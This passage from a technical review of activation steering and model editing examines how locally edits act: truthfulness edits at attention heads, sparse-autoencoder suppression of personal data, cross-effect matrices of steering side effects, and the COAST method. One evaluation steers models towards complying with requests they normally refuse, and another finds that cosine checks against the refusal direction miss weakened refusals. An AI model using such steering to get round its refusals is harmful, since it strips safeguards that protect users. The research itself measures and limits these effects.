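P₀ is the original model's probability and P is the edited model's. With τ = 0.1, the target 1/(2τ) is 5, so the edit should multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by e⁵, or about 148. The finite target discourages larger changes to the model than necessary.

The best edit at the 16 probed heads was about as effective as applying the same training to all the heads. The best edits at the random heads were often just as effective, even though these same heads had done badly before. The result at the probed heads is therefore much weaker evidence that truthfulness is located there than it would be by itself. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the full edit, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, editing any one of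 about 200 of the model's heads would be enough.

However, the edits are less local than they appear. The restriction applies to *b* but not to *a*, so the strength of an edit that writes through one random head can still depend on the other 31 heads in the layer. Wang and Veitch mention a constant strength as an alternative but chose the flexible version to get closer to the best possible edit. Repeating the single-head experiment with a constant strength would show how much this matters.

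The probed heads did have a small advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of scoring the text the model wrote. These heads may therefore be more closely connected with how the model ranks given answers, though Wang and Veitch do not consider this rigorous evidence of a location either.

The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, so it can't show that other claims about location are false. It does show that an edit at a few heads can be very effective even when edits at many other heads work equally well. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching the edited heads, since changes elsewhere could alter the model's answers, though it may not matter to someone who only wants truthful answers.

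### Suppressing personal data

The important control in the truthfulness study was a random location. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used random directions at a fixed location to test a method for stopping models from revealing personal data. The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has one direction, called its decoder direction, and the feature's activation is the amount of that direction in the sum.

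They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic clinical notes that each ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained autoencoders at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. For each combination, they selected the feature whose edit most reduced the log-probability of the correct personal data on ten examples, and then tested it on 50 others in nine prompt formats. The edit was

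h′ = h − 2zd

where *d* is the feature's decoder direction and *z* is its activation at that token. Where the feature is inactive, *z* is zero and the edit does nothing.

The first control replaced *d* with a random direction while keeping the size of the change at every token the same. Its results are averages over three random draws. A random direction may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so the second control used the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder, with the edits again matched in size and position.

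The selected feature lowered the average log-probability per token by at least 0.3 in 17 of the 36 cases. A drop of 0.3 reduces a typical token's probability by about a quarter. These 17 edits would count as successes by the usual standard. But in 8 of them, the random directions lowered the log-probability at least as much as the selected feature did, and in 12, at least half as much.

Lee and colleagues ran the second control in four cases, all for patients' names:

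| Model and layer | Change in log-probability, selected feature | Random directions (average) | Decoder directions (average) | Decoder directions stronger than the selected feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

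At layer 8 of Llama, the selected feature had more than twice the effect of random directions but a smaller effect than the average decoder direction. Decoder directions can be a harder control than random ones, just as the gibberish prompt in Turner and colleagues' study disrupted text more than noise did. The selected feature was also the top choice for all four types of personal data at that layer, so it is unlikely to represent names in particular.

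Only the edit at Llama's layer 16, for names, met the researchers' full standard. The standard required an edit to lower both the correct data's log-probability and its place in the model's ranking, with at least five times the effect of random directions on each. This is strict, but lowering the factor from five to two admits only two more cases.

The comparison with random directions ignores the sign of each effect, which can be misleading. For email addresses at layer 18 of Qwen, the selected feature lowered the log-probability by 0.44, while random directions raised it by 0.30. The score treats these effects as similar, although only the selected feature had a suppressing effect.

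In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues chose features by how often they were active instead of by log-probability. They set each feature to zero just before the personal data and measured how much of the model's preference for the original data over a substitute remained. For 146 of 150 features, the amount was within a factor of two of what remained after a random edit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a feature that did nothing could also count as indistinguishable from random. For email addresses in Llama, for example, the preference was 3.560 before any edit and 3.559 after the random one.

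### Matching the control to the edit

These results support the general rule that an edit needs a matched random control for both its intended effect and its side effects. Earlier studies often ran only one of these controls. Hao and Linzen compared the side effects of their number edit with those of random subspaces, while Zou and colleagues used random vectors to check an intended effect. Amnesic probing used random erasure as a control for damage to word prediction, which was the intended effect.

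Lee and colleagues used random directions as a control for the intended effect but not for side effects. They measured accuracy on general and medical questions before and after three of the edits. The Qwen edit lowered accuracy on one set of medical questions from 57.0% to 23.5%, which is about chance. If random directions of the same size do equal damage, the edit is too large, but if they do much less, the selected direction itself is entangled with answering questions.

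At layer 16 of Llama, accuracy rose by half a point to one point on the three question sets. This is consistent with good locality, but random directions of that size had almost no effect even on the names, so they might also have left accuracy nearly unchanged. The feature may also have been inactive on most of the questions, even though the edit changed a few answers. Reporting how often and how far the edit moved the hidden states on those questions would help distinguish these explanations.

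The search for a control should also be as extensive as the search for the edit. Lee and colleagues chose the best of several candidate features but averaged over random directions, which gave the selected feature an advantage. Its losses to random directions are therefore more convincing, while its narrow wins are less so. A fairer comparison would choose the best of an equal number of random directions on the same ten examples.

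Even the best of many random directions is too easy a control for an edit found by training. The MLP direction in GPT-2 would probably have beaten random directions of the same length, because DAS had trained it to change the answer. Giving the same training to a block with random weights exposed the problem. Similarly, Wang and Veitch gave their random heads the same training as the probed ones.

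## Side effects of steering across behaviours and features

Steering one concept and checking a few others can reveal a side effect, but testing whether almost any other vector would also cause it requires running the same checks on many vectors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards 67 behaviours, one at a time, and scored every response on all 67. The behaviours include giving minimal answers, using analogies, asking clarifying questions, adding security checks to code, showing empathy and refusing risky requests.

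The scores form a *cross-effect matrix*. Each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a measured behaviour, and each cell shows how much steering the row's behaviour changed the column's.

### How the matrix is built

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and one that suppresses it. The steering direction *v* is the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of prompt, scaled to length 1. They added it at one middle layer, to every token of the prompt and the response:

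h′ = h + αnv

*n* is the average length of a hidden state at that layer, so α = 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical hidden state. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

A side effect on a behaviour shows up only on prompts that could elicit that behaviour. A model has no reason to refuse a request for a scene about an astronaut, for example, so that prompt can't reveal a change in refusals. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

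Each prompt was steered at five evenly spaced strengths, with four responses sampled at each, giving 20 responses per prompt and about 128,000 per model. The range of strengths was the widest that kept the text coherent, meaning that its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and it was not too repetitive. In Gemma-3-4B, the limit on α in either direction ranged from 0.008 to 0.06, depending on the behaviour.

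Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged every response on each behaviour, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. To capture small changes, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking only the most probable rating.

For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where *s* is the score of one response, ᾱ is the average strength, and the sums cover all 20 responses. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on some scale, and the average scores for initiative are 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9 as steering pushes the model towards minimal answers. The slope is −0.27. The cell holds the average slope over all 96 prompts. Because some behaviours tolerate stronger steering than others, Ong and colleagues multiply this average by the width of the range before they compare cells.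 In the example the range is 4 wide, so the total change is −1.08 points.

That total is the change between suppressing the steered behaviour and amplifying it. Steering in only one direction from the unsteered model covers half that range, so it should produce about half the change.

The slope also misses any damage that strong steering does equally in both directions. If the five scores were 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.1, for example, the slope would be exactly zero. The matrix therefore includes changes that reverse when the steering reverses, but not those that grow with the square of the steering strength, as the loss did in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model.

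### How common the side effects were

Steering reliably changed 52 of the 67 behaviours as intended in each Gemma model, and 47 in Qwen. The table shows how steering each of these behaviours affected all the others.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect (%) | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Median size of a significant side effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
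| Significant side effects above half a point (%) | 7 | 23 | 22 |
| Variance explained by the largest single pattern (%) | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by cosine similarity (%) | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Variance explained by its best variant (%) | 21 | 23 | 19 |

Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 others, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. These counts include a correction for running thousands of tests, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the significant results. The design could not detect changes much smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points, so many of the remaining pairs of behaviours may have smaller side effects.

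Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the matrix is unlikely to be the result of push length alone. But the control covered just six cells and one random seed, and the personal-data experiments showed that directions taken from a model's own features can be a stricter control than random ones.

Each column of the matrix provides a stricter control, because it shows how about 50 real steering directions affect the same behaviour. Some behaviours change under many of these directions. The measured behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour alone. In six of the nine strongest side effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B, the affected behaviour is either initiative or giving examples. For instance, steering towards secure code raised initiative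 by 0.92 points. Concluding that the model links security with initiative would first require comparing that figure with the rest of the initiative column.

### One pattern behind most of them

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Each steered behaviour has one number, each measured behaviour has another, and the product of the two predicts the corresponding cell. Behaviours such as initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation step by step have high numbers as targets, while minimal answers and punchy copy have negative ones. So most of the variance comes from steering vectors changing how much the model elaborates.

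Ong and colleagues estimate the number of patterns with the *participation ratio*, calculated from the matrix's singular values σ:

(Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

The ratio would be 5 for five equally strong patterns and 1 for a single pattern. With all measured behaviours on the same scale, the three matrices have ratios of 4.6 to 4.9. Shuffling their entries raises the ratios to between 23 and 26.

Three checks count against the possibility that the judge produced this pattern by giving long answers higher scores on everything. In unsteered text, the largest pattern in the same 67 scores explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. A model in which steering changes length and length changes the scores explains 11% to 19% of the matrix. Correcting the scores for length did not weaken the pattern. The steered behaviours with the highest numbers do lengthen the responses most, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94,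 but the responses seem to gain content as well as words.

Elaboration explains less than half of the side effect for 43% to 50% of the significant pairs, and removing it leaves the sign of most effects unchanged. Still, the result suggests an easy first step for a practical locality test. Researchers who steer any behaviour in these models should check whether the vector mainly makes answers longer and fuller before they look for subtler connections.

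### Why similarity cannot predict opposite signs

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs, as this pair did. When the researchers split the prompts in half at random, at least 95% of the opposite-sign pairs kept both signs in both halves.

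Researchers often use the cosine similarity between two steering directions to estimate whether steering along one will affect the other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives one value for each pair, while the matrix has separate entries for the effect of *a* on *b* and of *b* on *a*. If those effects have opposite signs, a cosine that predicts both are positive is wrong about one of them. The same holds for any symmetric measure, including the causal inner product.

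A small example shows how opposite signs can arise. Suppose the steering directions for thoroughness and disclosure are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that later layers produce thoroughness in proportion to the hidden state's dot product with (1, −0.5), and disclosure in proportion to its dot product with (0.5, 1).

| Steered behaviour | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
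| Thoroughness, adding (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure, adding (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |

Each vector changes its own behaviour by 1 and the other by half as much, in opposite directions. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, so it does not detect these side effects. It compares only the two vectors, whereas a side effect depends on the vector added and on what the later layers respond to.

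Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts side effects. They fitted a line from cosines to side effects using all but one behaviour, predicted the effects of the behaviour left out, and repeated this for each behaviour. Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance. The best variant explained 23%, but the Gemma models and Qwen had different best variants, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

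Asymmetry is only part of the explanation. A symmetric measure gets exactly one sign right in each pair whose two effects have opposite signs. If it also predicted all the other signs correctly, it would be right about 87% to 91% of the effects in these two-way pairs. Cosine similarity therefore also misses most of what a symmetric measure could capture.

To check whether a new steering vector is safe, some researchers compare it with the model's refusal direction and treat a low cosine as a sign that the vector won't weaken refusals. Across the three models, the correlation between that cosine and the measured effect on refusals was between −0.22 and −0.11. The confidence intervals include zero but exclude the moderate positive correlation that the check depends on.

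### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues used the same distinction between the vector added and the model's response to predict side effects without steering. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses, record the hidden states at the steered layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score the text.
2. For each behaviour *j*, train a linear probe r_j that predicts its score from the later hidden state.
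3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one.
4. For a steering direction v_i, calculate r_j·(Wv_i).

The matrix maps the steering vector to the later layer, and the probe estimates its effect on behaviour *j* there. Swapping *i* and *j* can change the result. In the example above, if the probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1) and W is the identity matrix, the forecasts are 0.5 and −0.5, which are correct.

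The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had withheld from it, and included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for each newly steered behaviour. The last row gives the estimated score of a perfect forecast, which is below 1 because the measured side effects are noisy.

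| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe and W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Perfect forecast (estimate) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Among the tenth of side effects that the forecasting method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from chance. However, the forecasting method ranks side effects better, and it covers behaviours without a working steering direction, where cosine similarity can't be used.

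The forecast also misses most of the largest effects. The tenth of effects it ranked highest contained only 18% to 23% of the actual largest tenth. When there is time to check only five behaviours, choosing the five that usually move most under steering works better. Between 42% and 54% of those choices were among the largest side effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecast's choices. But identifying those behaviours requires a cross-effect matrix.

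Most of the error comes from the probes. When the researchers replaced W's prediction with the actual change in the hidden state after steering, the rank correlation rose by 0.05 on Gemma-3-12B and fell slightly on the other two models. When they refitted the vectors r_j to steered data, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Evidently, the direction that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text differs from the one that best predicts how steering will change that behaviour.

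All of these figures depend on the judge. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.93). One of the researchers also rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but started from ratings drafted by a language model. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across behaviours, and reached the intended minimum of 0.70 for only four. If a judge confuses two behaviours, its scores may overstate the coupling between them.

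The matrix also averages over very different prompts. How a side effect varied between prompt sets was barely reproducible on Gemma-3-4B, so an average near zero doesn't rule out a large effect on some kind of request. All three models have at most about 12 billion parameters, which is small for a current system.

### Interference between unrelated features

The steering vector for a broad behaviour such as thoroughness could contain several concepts. Sparse autoencoder features, which the personal-data study also used, are smaller units to steer, and each usually has a short description, such as "references to locations". *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering one feature changes another with an unrelated meaning.

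The *interference* between two features here means the cosine similarity of their directions. A separate score measures how similar the features are in meaning. GPT-4o-mini described each feature, another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity of those vectors. Most pairs of features interfere little. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs had an interference below 0.1.

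The researchers picked 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small, two small language models. For each target they chose other features with dissimilar meanings and various levels of interference, about 2,700 in Pythia and 7,200 in GPT-2. They steered along each of these and measured whether the next-word predictions moved towards the target. The measure is

c = Σ P(t) · max cos(e_t, e_u)

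where P(t) is the probability of token *t*, *e* stands for a token's embedding vector, and the maximum is over the tokens *u* that activate the target feature most. If the target is a feature for places, *c* rises when the model gives more probability to words like "London".

In one example, a sentence about where "we" will go next week, steering Pythia along a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2. Overall, the higher the interference, the more the predictions moved towards the target, even in a regression that controlled for similarity of meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2, by a factor of roughly a hundred before the researchers filtered out features that did not work on their own targets.

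The effect sizes are best cases, because for each sentence Gong and colleagues tried strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the one that moved the output furthest towards the target. A direction that lowers the probability of "London" at positive strengths can therefore still score well at negative ones. The comparison between high and low interference is more trustworthy, since they tried the same range of strengths for both.

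In a second experiment, the researchers steered with gradients calculated from the words that activate each feature, instead of with the feature's own direction. The effects were about ten times larger, but they no longer depended much on interference. Overlap between feature directions explains some side effects of steering with sparse features, but the larger effects in this study must have had another cause.

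Some of the overlap may also reflect real connections that the descriptions miss. Gong and colleagues had two language models examine 459,229 pairs that had high interference in both Pythia and GPT-2 but dissimilar descriptions. At least one of the models found a plausible relation in 27.7% of them. For example, one pair had a feature for playing cards and another for economic studies, which are plausibly related because there is an economist named Card. The two models often disagreed about which pairs were related, so the percentage is rough. In a separate test, one of the models had to choose the more closely related of two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions. It chose the pair with higher interference 64.3% of the time.

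### Choosing features that steer cleanly

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether a researcher could tell in advance which features will have few side effects. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, adding a feature's direction with α = 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and calculated two scores:

- *Stability* compares the change in all the logits in one passage with the average change over all passages. It is the average size of the cosine between the two, so it is 1 if the edit always changes the logits in the same proportions.
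- *Collateral spread* counts the features at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, and divides by the size of the change in the logits.

Collateral spread counts every feature that moves, including those that should, so it is not quite a locality test. If a feature for London also activates later features for England and the Thames, all of them count as collateral.

Duan predicted both scores from statistics that require no steering. These include how crowded a feature's direction is (its average absolute cosine with its nearest neighbours), how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction directly affects the logits. On unseen features, the rank correlation for the number of later features moved was 0.56 in GPT-2 Small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

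Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.47, while the direct effect on the logits was the best in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46).

Duan then used the predictions to choose two groups of 25 to 32 features in each model, one with the best predicted scores and one with the worst. The groups were matched on the predicted size of their effect. The table gives their actual scores on new passages, and an asterisk marks a significant difference between the groups.

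| Model | Stability, best group | Stability, worst group | Collateral spread, best group | Collateral spread, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433* | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209* | 0.281 |

The choice of features improved both scores only in GPT-2. In Llama, it reduced the collateral spread by about a quarter but did not make the effects more stable. Comparing the two extremes also overstates the method's benefit, because a random group of GPT-2 features had a spread of 3.83, which was not significantly worse than that of the best group.

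The edits were very weak. In GPT-2, steering changed a typical logit by less than 0.02, and the KL divergence from the original predictions was zero to three decimal places. Practical steering uses much larger changes, and the advantage in collateral spread shrank when Duan merely doubled the strength.

### Telling the causes apart

The three studies point to four reasons why an edit might fail a locality test. The steering direction may overlap with another concept's direction. The examples used to find it may have mixed the two concepts. Later layers may combine the steered concept with others. Finally, the edit may be too strong. None of the studies separates all four reasons, but their measurements suggest how a researcher could.

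In a toy model, the hidden state has three entries. The first, *p*, is the concept to steer and starts at 0. The second, *q*, is an unrelated concept. The third, *c*, is a context feature that equals 1 in one text and 0 in another. Steering should add α to *p*, and the researcher measures the change in the model's output for the unrelated concept.

- If the concepts share a direction, the output for the unrelated concept is q + 0.3p.
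- With mixed examples, the output is just *q*, but the researcher has found the direction (1, 0.3, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0).
- If later layers combine features, the output is q + 0.3pc.
- If the problem is excessive strength, the output is q + 0.3p².

| Cause | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = −1 | α = 1, direction from balanced examples | α = 1, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
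| Mixed examples | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Later layers | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Excessive strength | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A single test at α = 1 gives 0.3 in every case. The other columns distinguish the cases, although real side effects will often have more than one cause.

The first step is to measure side effects at a range of steering strengths, both positive and negative. Half the difference between the side effects at α and −α is the part that changes sign with the steering, and half their sum is the part that stays the same. If the part that stays the same makes up most of the side effect and shrinks much faster than the intended effect at lower strengths, the edit was too strong.

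Excessive strength does not explain most of Ong and colleagues' matrix, since they limited the strength in advance and measured only the part of each effect that reverses when the steering is reversed. They also tested whether the scores followed a straight line. The test rejected a straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fit only a little. When Gong and colleagues moved to a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, they suspected that their best vectors had damaged it, so they cut the strength to a quarter. Even then, 149 of 174 vectors lowered its accuracy on a common-sense test.

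If a side effect persists at low steering strengths, the researcher can next check the data that produced the direction. Suppose the prompts for "thorough" all ask for long answers and those for "not thorough" all ask for short ones. The difference between their average activations will contain length as well as thoroughness. The researcher can have a judge score the model's responses to both sets of prompts on other behaviours, then build new pairs in which the two sets score equally on everything but the target. If steering along the new direction no longer produces the side effect, the old examples caused it.

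This might explain part of the elaboration pattern. Prompts that elicit more of almost any helpful behaviour could also elicit a fuller answer, in which case most of the vectors would share an elaboration component. Ong and colleagues rule out the related explanation that the behaviours occur together in the model's ordinary responses, because the pattern is much weaker in unsteered text. But they do not report a test with examples balanced for elaboration. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that accidental biases of this kind contribute substantially to the effect of steering on individual inputs, and that steering some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect.

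A sparse feature has no contrasting prompts to rebalance, so the nearest equivalent is how often it is active together with other features. In Duan's study, predictions from co-activation alone had a correlation of 0.20 with the number of later features moved in GPT-2, compared with 0.51 for predictions from the geometry of the feature's direction. In Pythia, the correlations were 0.19 for co-activation and 0.09 for geometry. The comparison gave geometry an advantage, because its predictions used six statistics and those from co-activation used two.

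To test whether later layers produce a side effect, the researcher can keep the edit but replace the outputs of all later layers with those from an unedited run, so that the edit can reach the logits only directly. If the side effect disappears, later layers produced it. This test works even if those layers combine the features in the same way for every text, a case that the last column of the toy table would not show.

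Ong and colleagues' forecasts improved on all three models when W carried the steering vector forward by a few layers, which is indirect evidence that those layers change which behaviours the vector affects. Duan's stability scores fit this. A fixed overlap between directions would change the logits in roughly the same way in every passage, but stability was lower in models with more layers after the steered one: above 0.8 in Pythia (one layer), between 0.5 and 0.65 in GPT-2 (four), and about 0.2 in Gemma (13) and Llama (15). The four models differ in other ways, so steering one model at several layers would be a better test.

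A shared direction is the remaining explanation if the side effect is proportional to the steering strength, persists with balanced examples, and reaches the output without help from later layers. Researchers can test for this directly by taking the dot product of the steering vector with the vector used to read out the other concept. At the last layer, that second vector is the difference between two unrelated output vectors, such as "table" minus "river", and the dot product gives the change in their logit difference, apart from the effects of rescaling. At earlier layers, it has to be a probe, so the test has all the weaknesses of probes. Researchers can then subtract the overlapping component from the steering vector, restore the intended effect to its original size, and steer again. If the side effect falls by the predicted amount, the features share a direction at that layer.

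Differences in method help explain why cosine similarity predicted side effects between Gong and colleagues' sparse features but hardly any between Ong and colleagues' behaviours. Gong and colleagues deliberately included pairs with a high cosine and measured only the next word, in models with 6 and 12 layers. Ong and colleagues measured whole responses from models with 28 to 48 layers, in which each generated word influences the ones after it. Shared directions probably matter in both cases, but Ong and colleagues' setup leaves much more room for other causes.

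Side effects of steering are evidence that the model's features are entangled only when they come from shared directions or from combination in later layers. They can also come from faults in the researcher's data (mixed examples) or in the edit (too much strength).

### When a side effect belongs to the concept

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its initiative score by 0.90 points. The judge's instructions define a minimal answer as one that contains only what the user asked for, and initiative as volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for. Even a perfect edit would therefore have to lower initiative, so the drop is not evidence of a flaw in the vector. Similarly, if an edit moves a city to Japan, the city's continent should change to Asia.

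Ong and colleagues checked how many side effects involve pairs of behaviours that exclude each other in unsteered text. They counted a pair as mutually exclusive if a high score on either behaviour came with a low score on the other at least 95% of the time. Such pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant side effects, almost exactly their share of all pairs, so mutual exclusion doesn't explain why so many behaviours affect each other. The check does not cover behaviours that imply each other, such as giving a full explanation and including an example.

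Opposite signs can also be legitimate. A more thorough answer has more room to mention uncertainty, while an answer that dwells on uncertainty may cover less of the topic. If so, a person following the same two instructions would show the same asymmetry, and the model would be using both concepts correctly.

To check whether a side effect comes from the concept or from the edit, a researcher can produce the same change with a prompt instead of editing the hidden states. For example, they could ask the model for a more thorough answer, adjust the wording until thoroughness rises as much as it did under steering, and compare the other scores. Turner and colleagues did something similar when they compared their wedding vector with the word "weddings". A side effect that appears with both methods probably belongs to the concept, or at least to how the model represents it, while one that appears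 only under steering comes from the edit. A prompt can also have side effects of its own, as "weddings" did on unrelated text. Using several differently worded prompts would help, since an effect that belongs to the concept should appear with all of them.

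## Edits designed to limit unintended change

If a side effect comes from the edit rather than the concept, a better edit might avoid it. Three methods from 2026 include a limit on unintended change when they calculate the edit. COAST steers a model, MANCE erases a concept, and the third, an autoencoder, does both.

### Steering to the nearest state

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that ordinary steering treats a shift in any direction as equally harmful. We can see why by scaling the hidden state *h* and the concept direction *d* to length 1. The goal is a new state *x*, also of length 1, with a chosen alignment *a* to the concept, so that d·x = a. Many states meet this condition. In three dimensions they form a circle, like the points at one latitude on a globe.

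Suppose h = (0.8, 0.6, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and a = 0.6. Adding 0.75d to h gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.75), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), the point on the circle closest to h. This fixed-length version of steering is called Slerp, short for spherical linear interpolation.

The closest state does the least damage only if all directions matter equally. If the model relies heavily on the first coordinate and rarely uses the second, it would be better to keep the first near 0.8 and let the second change more. COAST calculates this trade-off. The side effect on another feature with direction *f* is f·(x − h), and the average of its square over all other features is the cost:

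J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues instead use the average of hhᵀ over ordinary hidden states. This *second-moment matrix* has the average square of each coordinate on its diagonal and the average product of each pair of coordinates off the diagonal. It penalizes movement heavily along directions where ordinary states have large components, and the products account for features that tend to be active together. The researchers estimated a matrix for each edited location from 100,000 tokens of web text.

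COAST minimises J(x) subject to |x| = 1 and d·x = a. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the solution is Slerp. Otherwise, COAST starts from the Slerp point and moves along the circle in the direction that lowers J fastest. Nguyen and colleagues prove that infinitely small steps lead to the lowest possible value of J, but they took a single larger step in their experiments.

In the table, Σ weights the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1. The costs exclude the change along *d*, which is the same for every allowed state.

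| Edit | New state | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slerp | (0.64, 0.48, 0.60) | 0.027 |
| COAST, one step | (0.67, 0.44, 0.60) | 0.020 |
| Lowest possible cost | (0.73, 0.32, 0.60) | 0.012 |

### How much the matrix helped

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models towards complying with requests they normally refuse. They checked for damage with six sets of 100 questions on subjects such as science, common sense and arithmetic. At the same success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain vector addition. But Slerp, which doesn't use the matrix, did almost as well as COAST. The figures below are averages over all steering strengths.

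| Model | Success, Slerp (%) | Success, COAST (%) | Accuracy, Slerp (%) | Accuracy, COAST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

These differences are small and are reported without margins of error. The most consistent is in arithmetic word problems, where COAST was better by 0.3 to 2.3 points on all four models.

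Most of the advantage over plain addition must therefore come from something COAST and Slerp share. A likely candidate is their adaptive target. For each token, the researchers multiplied *a* by the size of the state's existing alignment with the concept, an adjustment they did not make for plain addition. Since *a* lies between −1 and 1, the edit can shrink or reverse the concept's component but never enlarge it. A state with an alignment of 0.02 ends up between −0.02 and 0.02, so it hardly moves. On unrelated questions, where most states presumably have little to do with the concept, the adaptive target alone would preserve accuracy.

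Where Slerp did better than COAST, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that COAST's step was too large. But they also prove that any step size up to 0.5 lowers the cost, and they used 0.3. If COAST lowered the cost and accuracy still fell, either the fall was noise or the cost does not reliably predict accuracy differences this small.

The reported correlation between cost and accuracy in Qwen is below −0.9 for all six question sets. But each point is one method at one steering strength, and stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy whatever matrix is used. The plain squared distance |x − h|² might therefore correlate with accuracy just as well.

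The second-moment matrix is also limited because it measures how large ordinary states are along a direction, but not how strongly later layers respond to it. COAST would therefore count movement along one of Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions as a small change, even though it alters the output.

The damage test used different data from the web text used to build the matrix, so COAST could not have been fitted to the test questions. However, the test covered arithmetic and general knowledge, which are only distantly related to refusals. Scoring related behaviours, as in Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix, would be a harder test.

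### Erasing with the neighbours as a guide

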